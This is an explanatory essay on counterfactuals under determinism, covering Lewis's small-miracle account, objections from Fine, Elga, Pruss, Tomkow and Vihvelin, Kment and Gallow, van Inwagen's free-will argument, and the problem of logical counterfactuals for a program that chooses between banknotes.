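# Lewis's small miracles and counterfactuals that contradict arithmetic

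## What does "if I had acted otherwise" ask when the laws fix everything?

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". People use counterfactuals to assign blame, look for causes or make plans, and philosophers have argued since at least the 1940s about what makes one true. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past and the laws allow only one course of events, so it is unclear what someone who talks about another course is describing. The American philosopher David Lewis answered that they are describing a world that shares the actual past until a small, local breach of the actual laws (a "small miracle"), after which events follow those laws again. The problem is worse for an agent that is a computer program, because arithmetic determines its output, and it is much less obvious what a small breach of arithmetic would be.

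### A hand that stays down

Suppose a committee of nine is voting on a motion. Four members raise their hands in favour, four vote against, and Vera, undecided, keeps her hand on the table. A tie counts as a defeat, so the motion fails. Afterwards a colleague tells her that if she had raised her hand, the motion would have passed. He seems to be right.

Now suppose that the laws of nature are deterministic: together with the complete state of the world at one time, they fix its state at every other time. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, gave a version that looks only forward, in terms of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete and consistent way things could have been. On his definition the laws are deterministic if no two possible worlds are exactly alike up to some time, differ after it, and never violate those laws. (Whether anybody could predict the future is a separate matter.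 Determinism concerns what the laws entail, and people may be hopeless at working that out.)

Let H be a complete description of the world's history up to the day before Vera's birth, let L be all the laws, and let N be the statement that Vera keeps her hand down at the vote. Determinism gives

H and L together entail N.

Equivalently, "Vera raises her hand" entails that H is false or L is false. So every possible world in which she raises her hand has a different past from the actual one, or breaks an actual law, or both. Bennett (1984) points out in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* that if two worlds strictly obey the same deterministic laws and differ at one time, they differ at every earlier time. A world that obeys the actual laws and in which Vera raises her hand therefore differs from the actual world even in the Jurassic, though perhaps only in the position of some particles.

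Most people would hold both the past and the laws fixed without noticing any conflict. If Vera had raised her hand, they would say, the dinosaurs would still have died out when they did, and gravity would still have worked. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016), using the example of a blink rather than a vote, shows that a determinist cannot keep both judgements in full. If H and L would both still have been true, then whatever they jointly entail would still have been true. That includes N, so if Vera had raised her hand, she would have kept it down, which is absurd.

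Dorr thinks it goes too far to accept the absurdity and say that all talk of acting otherwise is empty in a deterministic world. His argument is persuasive. People are good at judging conditionals about dominoes and billiard balls, such as "if that domino fell, the bell would ring", and they judge them in much the same way whether or not the physics is deterministic. It would be strange if determinism made all of those judgements mistaken.

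Another way to resist the argument is to deny its middle step, that anything that follows from what would have been true would also have been true. Dorr grants that this principle looks doubtful in some cases, such as those with impossible suppositions or infinite sets of premises. But Vera's raised hand is a possible supposition, and the argument needs only two premises, H and L. The remaining options are to give up a little of the laws, as Lewis does, or a little of the past, as Dorr does. Their dispute is hard to follow without first seeing how Lewis thinks counterfactuals work.

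### When a counterfactual is true

Robert Stalnaker and Lewis developed the standard theory in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It is based on closeness, a ranking of possible worlds by how similar they are to the actual one. Lewis writes the counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" as A □→ C, and *Causation* gives this rule for it:

A □→ C is true if and only if either

1. there is no possible world where A is true, or
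2. some world where A and C are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false.

In other words, making A true along with C takes less of a departure from actuality than making A true without C. If there are closest worlds where A holds, the rule is simply that C must hold in all of them. Lewis did not want to assume that there are always closest worlds. Suppose Vera's hand had been more than a metre above the table. A world where it is at 1.1 metres may be closer than one where it is at 1.2, a world at 1.01 metres closer still, and so on without end.

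He put two formal requirements on the ranking. Any two worlds must be comparable, though ties are allowed, and the actual world must be closer to itself than any other world is. The second requirement determines the truth value of counterfactuals whose antecedent A (the "if" part) is true. The closest A-world is then the actual world, so A □→ C is true exactly when C is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a dry match that nobody strikes. In one possible world, somebody strikes it in the ordinary room, which contains oxygen, and it lights. In another, somebody strikes it in a room without oxygen, and it doesn't light. The second world differs from the actual world in two respects and the first in only one, so the first is closer, and "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true. But "if I had struck this match in a room without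 oxygen, it would have lit" is false, because its antecedent is false in the first world, which leaves only the second, where the match doesn't light.

So adding a detail to the antecedent can turn a true counterfactual into a false one, and Lewis and Stalnaker took this to refute the older idea that a counterfactual is a claim about every world where the antecedent holds. The ranking also solves a problem that Nelson Goodman could not solve in 1947. Goodman wanted to derive "it would have lit" from the striking of the match, the laws and a list of background facts, but he could not find a rule for choosing the facts. The list should include the presence of oxygen but not the fact that the match stays unlit, even though that fact is also logically compatible with the striking. The obvious rule, which keeps whatever facts would still have obtained if somebody had struck the match, is circular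 because it is itself a counterfactual.

Vera's case works in the same way up to a point. In some worlds where she raises her hand, the chairman counts correctly, and in others he miscounts. The miscount is a needless extra departure, so the colleague's remark is true. But determinism adds a complication that was absent from the match example. Each of these worlds also has either a broken law or a different past, and the truth condition alone does not settle which of the two is the smaller departure. In 1973 Lewis already leaned towards breaking a law. He wrote that similarity of laws is "weighty, but not sacred", and that a small miracle may be justified if it lets two worlds match perfectly over a larger region. He later turned this into an explicit order of priorities.

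### Why choosing needs counterfactuals

Anyone who has to make choices will find it hard to do without "would have" and stick to what happens, even if they find all this too metaphysical. Deciding between two options means comparing what would come of each, but the chooser will take only one. Hajek notes in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that, taken literally, an action nobody performs has no consequences.

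Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, builds this into its arithmetic. In a common formulation the score of an act a is

U(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) · V(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, V(o) is how much the agent values an outcome, and P(a □→ o) is how confident the agent is that o would happen if it did a. Suppose that before the vote Vera values the motion's passing at 10 and its failure at 0. She is 70% confident that it would pass if she raised her hand and 40% confident that it would pass if she did not. Raising her hand scores 7 and keeping it down scores 4. If she then keeps it down anyway, out of nerves, the 7 belongs to an act that never takes place, and everything behind that number is a belief about what would have happened.

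Determinism also causes trouble if we use conditional probability instead, asking how likely the motion is to pass *given* that she raises her hand, without considering other worlds. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a paper on how an artificial agent ought to choose. Given an accurate enough description of a deterministic world, any act that the agent will not perform has probability zero. The probability of passing given a raised hand is the probability of both divided by the probability of a raised hand, so if she will not raise her hand, the calculation divides by zero.

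Adding a little artificial uncertainty about the act makes the division possible, but Soares and Fallenstein show that it can give the wrong comparison. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor option, and that will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike its circuits. If the agent assumes that it takes the best option, it should conclude that it is damaged, and it would pay a large sum to be reset. The best option then looks expensive because of what could cause the agent to take it, even though that cause doesn't affect what the option would achieve.

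### A program that returns 5

Vera's alternative act conflicts with physics and history taken together. For an agent that is a program, the conflict can be with arithmetic.

A five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note are on a table, and a program takes one of them by returning 5 or 10. The program receives a whole number and returns 10 if the number is prime and 5 if it is not. Today's input is 91, which is 7 × 13 although it looks prime, so the program returns 5. A() stands for the program's output on this input, understood as a mathematical fact about the code and not as an event inside a machine.

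The question "What would have happened if A() had been 10?" has two easy readings. In the first, a stray particle flips a bit in the processor and the machine outputs 10. That is possible, and Lewis's theory can treat it just as it treats Vera's hand, but the machine has then failed to run the program. Anyone who worked through the code with pencil and paper would still get 5. In the second, the programmer wrote a better rule. That is also possible, but the machine then runs a different program. If the code and input stay the same, A() can be 10 only if 91 is prime, and neither a change to the distant past nor a small miracle in the processor could make it prime.

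Soares and Fallenstein insist on the harder reading because the same program can run in more than one place, or somebody can predict it by studying its code, and then the outputs all have to agree. They think an agent should imagine varying "the *logical output* of the agent's decision algorithm", and not just the physical output of one piece of hardware. Whether they are right needs a separate argument, but anyone who accepts their view has to suppose something arithmetically false when considering any option that the program does not take.

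We can say precisely how false the supposition is. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Under these axioms, 0 is not the successor of any number (the successor of n is n + 1), and different numbers have different successors. The axioms also give rules for calculating sums and products, and they include the principle of induction, which says that if something holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. PA has no vocabulary for computers, but numbers can encode the steps of a computation, so "this program returns 5 on input 91" can be translated into the language of PA.

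A statement is provable in PA if it ends a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. If a program halts with some output, PA can prove that it does, because a proof can follow the run step by step. PA can also prove that the program returns nothing else. So "A() = 5" and "A() ≠ 10" are both theorems.

Explosion is the rule of classical logic that a contradiction entails every statement. Suppose P is both true and false. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any Q, and since P is also false, Q must be true. Now add "A() = 10" to PA as a supposition. PA proves that A() = 5, so 5 = 10. Different numbers have different successors, so we can count both sides down by five and get 0 = 5. But 5 is the successor of 4, and 0 is not the successor of any number. From this contradiction it follows that the program gets ten dollars, that it gets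 nothing, and every other statement.

Vera's case is different because there are possible worlds where she raises her hand. Some have the same past as the actual world but different laws, and others have the same laws but a different past, so we can ask which of these worlds is closest. "A() = 10" is true in no possible world. Philosophers call a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true a counterpossible. One that supposes a logical or mathematical falsehood, such as a different output from a fixed program, is a logical counterfactual. Clause 1 of Lewis's rule makes every counterpossible true, whatever its consequent, so the ranking of worlds is never used.

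This is a serious problem for a program that tries to choose using causal decision theory's formula. If it is certain that A() is not 10 and accepts Lewis's rule, it must be certain of "if A() were 10, o would happen" for every outcome o. Each outcome gets probability 1, so the probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the score for returning 10 is the sum of the values of all the outcomes. Any other option that the program knows it will not take gets the same score. A program that has not finished its calculation may not yet know which of its options is impossible, but there is still no possible world where 91 is prime.

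Here, unlike in Vera's case, we can question the principle that whatever follows from what would have been true would also have been true. The principle was safe in her case because a raised hand is possible. Dorr himself has doubts about it for impossible suppositions, and his example is that he is a poached egg. This is arguably impossible, and an impossibility entails everything, so the unrestricted principle implies that if he were a poached egg, he would be a normal human being. Most people would rather say that he would not. If they are right, some counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are false, and a theory could try to sort the true ones from the false.

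Lewis dealt with determinism by considering a world where one event somewhere in Vera's brain is different, but the rest of the actual past and nearly all of the actual laws are the same. Can we change arithmetic just as little, so that A() is 10 but the banknotes stay on the table and 7 × 12 is still 84? Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that nobody yet had a fully satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals.

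## How does Lewis arrive at a world with one small miracle?

Lewis worked out his order of priorities in answer to an objection that several philosophers raised in the 1970s. The best-known version comes from Kit Fine's 1975 review of Lewis's book *Counterfactuals*. Suppose Richard Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear attack, and he never pressed it. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true. But in one possible world where he presses it, the missiles launch and the war devastates the Earth, while in another, the signal fails in the wire and life goes on much as it actually did. The second world looks far more similar to the actual one, so if the closest worlds determine whether the counterfactual is true, it is false.

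The objection applies well beyond nuclear war. In a world where Vera raises her hand but the chairman miscounts, the motion fails as it actually did, and everything that depends on it goes on as before. So by the everyday standard, that world is more like ours than one where he counts correctly. By that standard, hardly anything anyone does would make a lasting difference, because some small later accident could always cancel it.

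### Four ranked criteria

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that everyday judgements of similarity are the wrong ones to use. His argument, which he credits to Pavel Tichý and Richard Hall, starts from two sentences that can both be true, "If Nixon had pressed the button, the world would be very different" and "If Nixon had pressed the button and the signal had failed, the world would not be very different." Every world where he presses the button and the signal fails is also a world where he presses the button. So if the closest worlds were the least different in the everyday sense, the failed-signal worlds would be the closest ones where he presses it, and the first sentence would be false.

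Lewis therefore starts from counterfactuals that people confidently accept or reject, and looks for a ranking of worlds that matches those judgments. People usually assume that the past would have been the same if the present had been different, but there are exceptions. Suppose Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. The last step uses a backtracking counterfactual, which says that the past would have been different if the present had been. Lewis thinks this is legitimate when the conversation has prompted it, but that people soon go back to holding the quarrel fixed. His ranking is meant for the ordinary way of talking, without backtracking.

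A simple recipe would cover most ordinary cases: keep the actual past until shortly before the time in question, change just enough to make the supposition true, and let the actual laws take over. Lewis considers this recipe and declines to make it the basic theory. It has no answer for suppositions about no particular time, such as "if gravity went by the inverse cube of distance". It also makes the past independent of the present by definition, which rules out time travel before anyone has looked at the evidence. He would rather have a ranking that treats past and future alike, and get the recipe's results from facts about the world. His priorities, in order, are:

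1. Avoid big miracles, which are widespread and diverse violations of the actual laws.
2. Maximise the region of space and time where the world matches the actual one perfectly, in every detail.
3. Avoid small miracles, which are localised and simple violations.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters that people care about enormously.

Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, remarks that Lewis rigged this list to answer Fine's objection, and Lewis is open about having done so. But Pruss also says it would be impressive to derive a difference between past and future from four criteria that mention neither.

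### Scoring the Nixon worlds

Lewis assumes that the laws are deterministic, the button works and the launch system is fully automatic, so nobody can stop an attack once it has begun. He then compares four kinds of world where Nixon presses the button.

The *war world* matches the actual world perfectly until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, which violates the actual laws. He presses the button, everything afterwards follows the actual laws, and the war happens.

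The *lawful world* contains no miracle. Like any lawful world where Vera raises her hand, it therefore differs from the actual one at every moment, and nothing guarantees that the differences shrink as we look further back. It does better than the war world on the third criterion, since it has no small miracle, but it has no perfect match anywhere, and perfect match ranks higher. (Bennett notes that a ban on miracles at the closest worlds would also answer Fine, since a signal that vanishes from a sound wire is itself a miracle, but the ban would leave only worlds like this one.)

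Fine's *fizzle world* begins like the war world, but just after Nixon presses the button, a second small miracle stops the signal. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, his gin bottle is emptier, a tape has recorded the click, the wire is very slightly warm, and light carrying an image of his finger is on its way into outer space. So the later history of this world resembles actual history without matching it. Lewis doubts that even the resemblance would last. Nixon's memoirs might be more sanctimonious, which would affect a few hundred readers and lead some of them to make different decisions at crucial moments. In any case, the fizzle world needs an extra miracle and gains only approximate similarity, which counts for little or nothing. Putting the second miracle earlier, so that a member of staff has already disconnected the button, doesn't help, for the same reason.

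In the *cover-up world*, the second miracle removes every trace. The fingerprint vanishes, innocent noise replaces the click on the tape, the wire cools without warming anything around it, the light loses its image and Nixon forgets what he did. From then on this world matches the actual one perfectly. It does much better than the war world on the second criterion but worse on the first.

| World | Big miracle? | Perfect match with the actual world | Small miracles | Roughly similar afterwards? |
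|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | No | The past, until shortly before the button-pressing | One | No |
| Lawful | No | Nowhere | None | No guarantee |
| Fizzle | No | The same as the war world | Two | Yes, at least for a while |
| Cover-up | Yes | Nearly all of the past and the future | One, besides the big miracle | Yes, exactly |

We can compare any row with the war world by reading from left to right and stopping at the first column where they differ. The war world does better in that column each time, so if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust.

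### What makes a miracle small

For Lewis, a miracle is an event in one world that violates the laws of another. He thinks nothing could break the laws of its own world, because a law is at least a regularity without exceptions. The extra neurons in the war world break the laws of the actual world but not the laws of the war world, whatever those are.

Two things make a miracle small. It occupies a small region of space and time, and it is simple in kind. A big miracle consists of many small ones, in different places and of different sorts. Making a pulse of current vanish from a wire is not like rearranging the magnetised grains on a tape, and each of these is at least as much of a miracle as the neurons in Nixon's brain. In a postscript of 1986, which Tomkow and Vihvelin quote in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Counterfactuals*, Lewis again describes the removal of traces as the work of many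 miracles together. Counting broken laws would not draw the same line. If one basic law governed currents, light and brains alike, the neurons and the cover-up would each break exactly one law. (Arithmetic has no obvious counterpart to this way of measuring violations.)

Pruss has an example where a preference for smaller miracles seems to give the wrong answer. This time Nixon does press the button, but the Soviets have buried a thousand independent devices along the cable, and these cut it before the signal gets through. Surely, if none of the devices had gone off, there would have been a holocaust. But it takes a thousand miracles to disable all the devices and still have Nixon press the button, whereas a miracle in one neuron is enough to make him lose his nerve, and then no device goes off because there is no signal to detect. So the world where he loses his nerve seems closer, and in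 that world there is no holocaust.

A defender of Lewis could say that a thousand identical failures are not diverse enough to make a big miracle. In that case the second criterion would decide, and it favours the later miracles, because they preserve actual history for slightly longer. But this defence depends on how much the number of failures matters relative to their variety, and Lewis gives no rule for that.

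### Leaving history and rejoining it

The four criteria do not distinguish past from future. Lewis thinks the difference comes from an asymmetry of miracles. A small miracle is enough for a world to diverge from actual history, but only a big one could make it rejoin actual history perfectly. If a small miracle could do that too, a world that shares our future would be as close to ours as one that shares our past.

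To explain why, he defines a determinant of a fact as a minimal set of conditions at another time which, together with the laws, is enough to guarantee the fact. If the laws are deterministic in both directions, every fact has at least one determinant at every other time. Lewis suggests that a fact usually has very few at any earlier time. Exceptions, such as a death caused by two bullets piercing the heart at once, are uncommon and mild. By contrast, he thinks that a fact has a huge number of determinants at later times, because everything that happens leaves widespread traces, and many separate combinations of these are each enough to guarantee it. A world where Nixon presses the button can therefore diverge from actual history by breaking the links between his not pressing it and a few earlier conditions, but to rejoin actual history it has to break the links with a vast number of later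 ones.

Lewis compares this to a wave that spreads out from a point. Every small sample of the wave fixes what happened at the source. The laws also allow a wave to contract from all sides onto a point, but this never happens. In the 1986 postscript he appeals to detective stories. Readers are supposed to admire the detective for finding and reading the traces, and nobody is surprised that the traces are there.

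Lewis thinks all this holds in worlds like ours but not in every possible world. In a world that contains a single atom, rejoining history is no harder than leaving it, so he accepts that the past there would depend on the present. He also admits that he does not know how to connect his asymmetry with that of entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder and tends to increase with time.

In the postscripts, Lewis also considers laws that leave some things to chance, under which every trace of the button-pressing might disappear by luck, without a miracle. He calls such a coincidence a quasi-miracle. His other example is a monkey that happens to type a 950-page dissertation on anti-realism. He counts a quasi-miracle against a world as heavily as a big miracle. Kment (2006), in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, finds the result implausible. He thinks that if the laws leave some chance that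 all the traces disappear, then they might have disappeared, though this would have been extremely unlikely.

### Gretta's egg

The missing connection with entropy turned out to be a serious problem. In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, Elga showed that a small miracle can sometimes be enough to rejoin actual history. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and at 8:05 there is a cooked egg in the pan. It seems true that if she hadn't cracked the egg, there would have been no cooked egg there at 8:05. For this to be true, the closest world should be one where a few neurons misfire just before 8:00 and she puts the egg back in the fridge. Elga constructs a rival to that world, using Newton's laws for simplicity.

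1. Take the complete state of the actual world at 8:05, with the position and velocity of every particle.
2. Reverse all the velocities. Newton's laws allow any motion to run backwards, so over the next five minutes the egg uncooks by giving up its heat to the pan. Vibrations in the pan and sound waves in the air converge on the egg and throw it up into its open shell, which closes around it.
3. Before letting this happen, shift a few molecules in the pan. The reversed process needs extraordinary coordination, and almost every state close to the reversed one leads to nothing more than an egg that sits in the pan and cools. The molecules that have moved hit their neighbours in the wrong way, those neighbours hit others, and the disturbance spreads until the waves fail to form. The egg never jumps.
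4. Make the corresponding change to the original state at 8:05, with the velocities the right way round, and use the laws to calculate what came before it. The calculation gives a past where the egg was already in the pan and Gretta never cracked it.
5. Join this past to the actual future from 8:05 onwards.

The result is a world with one small miracle, at 8:05. In this world Gretta doesn't crack the egg, but everything after the miracle is exactly as it actually is. The egg formed in the pan long ago as rotten slime, became fresher and fresher, and then warmed up, without ever being raw. Gretta remembers cracking it, but she never did. Shortly before 8:00, the walls and furniture of her kitchen gave off light that formed a false image of her cracking it. The region where things run backwards like this is tiny at 8:05 and larger at earlier times.

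This strange world does about as well on the four criteria as the one with the misfiring neurons. Each has one small miracle and no big one. The world with the misfiring neurons matches the actual world before 8:00, and the strange world matches it after 8:05. If they tie, the counterfactual about the cooked egg is false, because the egg is there in one of the closest worlds. Pruss adds that the future is probably longer than the past, perhaps infinitely longer, in which case the second criterion favours the strange world. He thinks it absurd that the age of the universe should affect an everyday counterfactual, and that seems right.

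Elga also identifies the mistake in the argument for the asymmetry of miracles. Just after 8:05, any world that has rejoined actual history contains all the traces of a cracked egg. Lewis assumed that none of these traces would exist just before the miracle, since nobody had cracked an egg, so the miracle would have to create them all. But the traces can already be there even if no egg was cracked. Even a great many traces, together with the laws, fall far short of guaranteeing that the event happened. The same reasoning applies to milk mixing into coffee, glass breaking and balloons popping, where a small change to the end state spreads quickly if we run the laws backwards.

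It is still clear that Gretta would have had no cooked egg, but the four criteria no longer imply this.

### Does the Nixon case survive?

Elga's example supposes that something did not happen. Pruss accepts the example but thinks this feature gives Lewis's side a possible reply. People who say "if Gretta hadn't cracked the egg" have in mind an intact egg that she leaves alone, not an egg that was never whole. Lewis's theory might then apply only to suppositions that some definite event did happen, such as Nixon pressing the button. This reply has some force, because disturbing a few molecules and running the laws backwards is a good way to stop a delicate process from having happened, but there is no reason to expect it to produce a past where Nixon walks over to a button and presses it.

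The restriction would, however, exclude suppositions that Pruss notes Lewis needs to define causation in terms of counterfactuals. For example, when people look for the cause of a fire, they ask what would have happened if nobody had dropped the match. Pruss also gives an example with a positive supposition. A steel ball hangs from a cable, one metre above a rubber pad, in a vacuum. Several torches cut the cable at once, and the ball falls and bounces back to 90 centimetres. Now suppose that, shortly after the cutting, the ball had been 80 centimetres up and had not been any higher in the previous two seconds. A miracle before that moment would have to be large, because the ball was hanging at one metre and there was no easy way to cut the cable early.

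A later miracle can be small. If events run backwards from the moment when the pad is most compressed, the pad supplies 90% of the energy that lifts the ball back to one metre, and heat and vibrations in the floor supply the rest. If a miracle diverts 22% of the pad's share, the pad supplies only about 70% (0.78 × 90%), so the ball gets about 80% of the energy, rises to 80 centimetres and falls back. In this case it is easier to rejoin actual history than to leave it.

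Pruss concludes that Lewis's account works for everyday counterfactuals because of how people choose them. People rarely ask what would have happened if A had been the case unless they can imagine how A could have come about, and they look for that in A's past. For example, the question of what Queen Victoria would be doing if she were alive today puzzles people until the speaker explains whether Victoria never died or has revived in her coffin. So people mostly ask about suppositions that a small earlier miracle could bring about, and Pruss thinks the difference between past and future comes from that selection. This conclusion undermines Lewis's explanation more than his verdicts. It matters least for someone choosing what to do, because Pruss says the obvious place for the miracle is then in the agent's mind.

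Tomkow and Vihvelin instead attack the explanation by supposing that Lewis is right about traces and asking whether a small miracle could then produce even the war world. In the actual world, earlier states of Nixon's brain cause him to leave the button alone. Like other facts, those states have left a great many determinants by the time he would press the button. These determinants guarantee the earlier brain states, which in turn guarantee that he doesn't press it. The extra neurons don't remove the determinants, so when he presses the button, the war world contains a combination of facts that the actual laws do not allow. Removing all the determinants would take a big miracle, and moving the miracle back in time only brings in earlier causes, with traces of their own.

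Given this argument and Elga's, Lewis loses the general asymmetry he wanted whether or not traces guarantee the events that left them. If they do, leaving actual history takes a big miracle. If they don't, a small miracle is sometimes enough to rejoin it. Tomkow and Vihvelin point out that the ordinary clues in detective stories are not determinants, since Sherlock Holmes would need only one determinant to solve a case.

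### Two ways to repair the account

Lewis does not keep the past entirely fixed. A match lying a foot from the box cannot suddenly be on the striking surface, so he allows a short transition in which the past differs, though not in any definite way. Tomkow and Vihvelin give up the fixed past altogether, because they think the past would differ in many more cases. For example, the backtracking counterfactual "If John F. Kennedy had run for a second term in 1964, he would not have been assassinated in 1963" seems clearly true.

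On their view, which follows Bennett and does without miracles, the whole past would have been different, but we usually can't say how. Suppose Suzy has thrown a brick through a window. If she hadn't thrown it, there would be no glass on the floor and the dog would not be howling. But if the window were intact, she might not have thrown the brick, or she might have missed, or a passing bird might have got in the way. Most events have several causes, so there are several ways to undo them. Each would have affected the present differently, and no single one is closest. The view explains why people find backtracking counterfactuals hard to judge, but it gives up the conviction that the distant past would have been exactly the same.

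Kment keeps the small miracle and changes what counts as similarity. He starts from Lewis's own doubt about whether approximate similarity, the fourth criterion, should count for a little or for nothing. The doubt came from an example by Sidney Morgenbesser, in which you bet on tails and a fair coin lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet on heads, you would have won, but this requires the coin to land the same way in a slightly different world. Schwarz, in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, argues that the example is irrelevant to the 1979 criteria, because the coin's landing is a matter of chance and Lewis meant the criteria for deterministic laws. Schwarz would give approximate similarity no weight. A commenter objected that the judgement seems just as good for a deterministic coin. Schwarz answered that if changing the bet would also change how the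 coin lands, it is no longer plausible that you would have won.

Kment thinks the real problem also affects perfect match. In his example, a device in a sealed box sends a signal at random to one of two other devices, and whichever one receives it draws the winning lottery ticket at random. The signal goes to the first device, and ticket 17 wins. There is no reason to think ticket 17 would still have won if the signal had gone to the second device. But a world where it does still win matches the actual world perfectly outside the box for the rest of time, so on Lewis's second criterion that world should be closer than one where another ticket wins. If you had bought ticket 17 from hundreds of miles away, however, you would have won, because buying a ticket doesn't replace the causes of the draw as rerouting the signal does.

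Kment concludes from such cases that a fact shared by two worlds makes them closer only if it has the same explanation in both. This principle gives the right result for Gretta's egg. In Elga's strange world, Gretta's memory of cracking the egg comes from an unlikely coordination of particles rather than from an egg, so the match after 8:05 doesn't count toward closeness. In the world with the misfiring neurons, everything before the miracle happens for the same reasons as in the actual world, so all of that match counts toward closeness.

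The principle also affects the laws, because laws help explain most facts. If the miracle meant that an actual law was no longer a law, facts that depend on that law would have a different explanation, and sharing those facts with the actual world would no longer make a world closer to it. Kment therefore rejects Lewis's claim that laws have no exceptions. In Kment's version, the closest worlds have exactly the actual laws but contain a small breach of them.

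But Kment's account of why the past stays fixed assumes that causes come before their effects. Lewis wanted to use counterfactuals to explain the direction of causation, so accepting this assumption would have made his explanation circular. People who don't share that aim can accept it more easily. They could even return to the simple recipe, which directly requires keeping the past, making a small change and following the laws from there. Elga's egg is not a problem for the recipe, because the recipe excludes worlds that differ from ours throughout the past. But the recipe doesn't specify how long before the event the change should begin. Tomkow and Vihvelin suspect that the only general answer is "early enough to alter whatever would have had to be different", which is another counterfactual.

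## Must a law be broken, or could the past have been different?

Lewis and Kment let an exception to the laws occur shortly before the act, while Tomkow and Vihvelin would rather have the whole past be different. These are not the only options. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, divides the puzzle into four claims. Each seems true, but if the actual laws are deterministic and nothing ever violates them, at least one must be false. In Vera's case the claims are:

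- *Same laws*: if Vera had raised her hand, there would have been no miracle.
- *Same start*: if Vera had raised her hand, the initial conditions of the universe would have been as they actually were.
- *Some difference*: at least one thing that is actually true would have been false if Vera had raised her hand.
- *Joint consequences*: if two things would have been true if Vera had raised her hand, then anything that follows from them together would have been true as well.

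Here, a miracle is any violation of the actual laws, large or small, and the initial conditions are the state of the universe during a brief period at its beginning.

The derivation of the contradiction starts with any truth, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Since the laws are deterministic, the actual initial conditions and the absence of miracles together entail that Paris is the capital. *Same laws*, *Same start* and *Joint consequences* then imply that Paris would still have been the capital if Vera had raised her hand. The same reasoning works for every other truth, including the truth that her hand stayed down. So every truth would still have been true, but *Some difference* implies that at least one would have been false.

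This is a contradiction only if a possible supposition can never lead both to a statement and to its denial. Gallow notes that in a 1981 letter to Bennett, Lewis sketched a theory without that assumption. The theory keeps the first three claims and drops *Joint consequences*, but Lewis did not endorse it.

Lewis gives up *Same laws* in his published view. Bennett and Dorr give up *Same start*, and Gallow gives up *Joint consequences*. Giving up *Some difference* would mean nothing depends on what anybody does. Gallow adds that it would ruin many good scientific explanations, because they work by describing what would have happened if some factor had been different.

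Lewis could try to soften his position by rejecting *Same laws* without asserting that there would have been a miracle. On most theories that allow this, he would have to say that there *might* have been one. Gallow finds that no easier to believe, because a person's choice does not seem to influence whether the laws hold.

### Could Vera have broken a law?

Lewis's view seems to give people extraordinary powers. In the 1970s, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, nobody can ever act otherwise than they do. Applied to Vera, his argument goes roughly as follows:

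1. The past and the laws together entail that Vera keeps her hand down.
2. So if she could have raised it, she could have made it false that the past and the laws were both as they actually are.
3. She could not have made the truth about the past false.
4. So she could have made a law false.
5. But nobody can make a law false, so she could not have raised her hand.

Lewis replied in 1981, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, that "could have made a law false" has two meanings. In the weak sense, Vera could have done something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been false. In the strong sense, she could have done something that would itself have violated a law or caused a violation. A person who could throw a stone faster than light would have the strong ability, because the throw would cause a violation. So would a person who could move their own hand faster than light. Lewis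 thinks that people like Vera have only the weak ability.

His reason is the order of events in the miracle world. First a few neurons fire in a way that violates the actual laws, then Vera decides to vote for the motion, and then her arm goes up. Neither the rising arm nor anything it causes violates those laws. The miracle happens before the act and helps to cause it, so the act does not cause the miracle.

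If van Inwagen means the weak sense, Lewis rejects step 5. If he means the strong sense, Lewis accepts that nobody can make a law false, but denies that step 4 follows. In the strong sense, a person may be able to make a combination of two truths false without being able to make either one false. In Dorr's example, Polly could raise her arm but doesn't, and Quentin is asleep, which she cannot affect. So two things are true: Quentin is asleep, and Polly raises her arm if and only if Quentin is awake. Raising her arm would not rule out that he is asleep, nor would it rule out the "if and only if" statement, which would be true if he were awake. But the two statements together entail that she doesn't raise her arm, so raising it would rule out their combination.

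Lewis's reply requires the miracle to happen at least a moment before the act. If the miracle were in Vera's decision, and the decision were part of her act, the act itself would violate a law and she would have the strong ability after all. But if the miracle comes earlier, something in the past depends on what she does, and Lewis also holds that when one event would not have happened without a second, separate event, the second is among its causes. To avoid saying that acts cause earlier events, he suggests that the immediate past would have been different, but not in any definite way, so no particular earlier event depends on the act. Dorr does not see how this fits Lewis's own ranking, which favours the latest small miracle that suffices.

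The puzzle about counterfactuals can also be used against van Inwagen's argument. In a 2014 handout, Dorr sets out the two arguments side by side, and their premises match. Where one has "Vera has no choice about the distant past", the other has "the distant past would have been the same if Vera had acted differently". The premises about the laws match in the same way, as do those about what follows from the past and the laws together. Many people can accept van Inwagen's conclusion, so they keep all his premises. But the conclusion of the counterfactual argument is absurd, so one of its premises must be false, however obvious it looks. Someone who rejects that premise but keeps the matching one about choice needs a reason for treating them differently, since much the same intuitions support both.

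### A past that is almost the same

Bennett's theory of 1984 gives up *Same start*. It considers only worlds that obey the actual laws throughout, and selects those most like the actual world at the time of the supposition, so the past differs all the way back. (Bennett later had second thoughts.)

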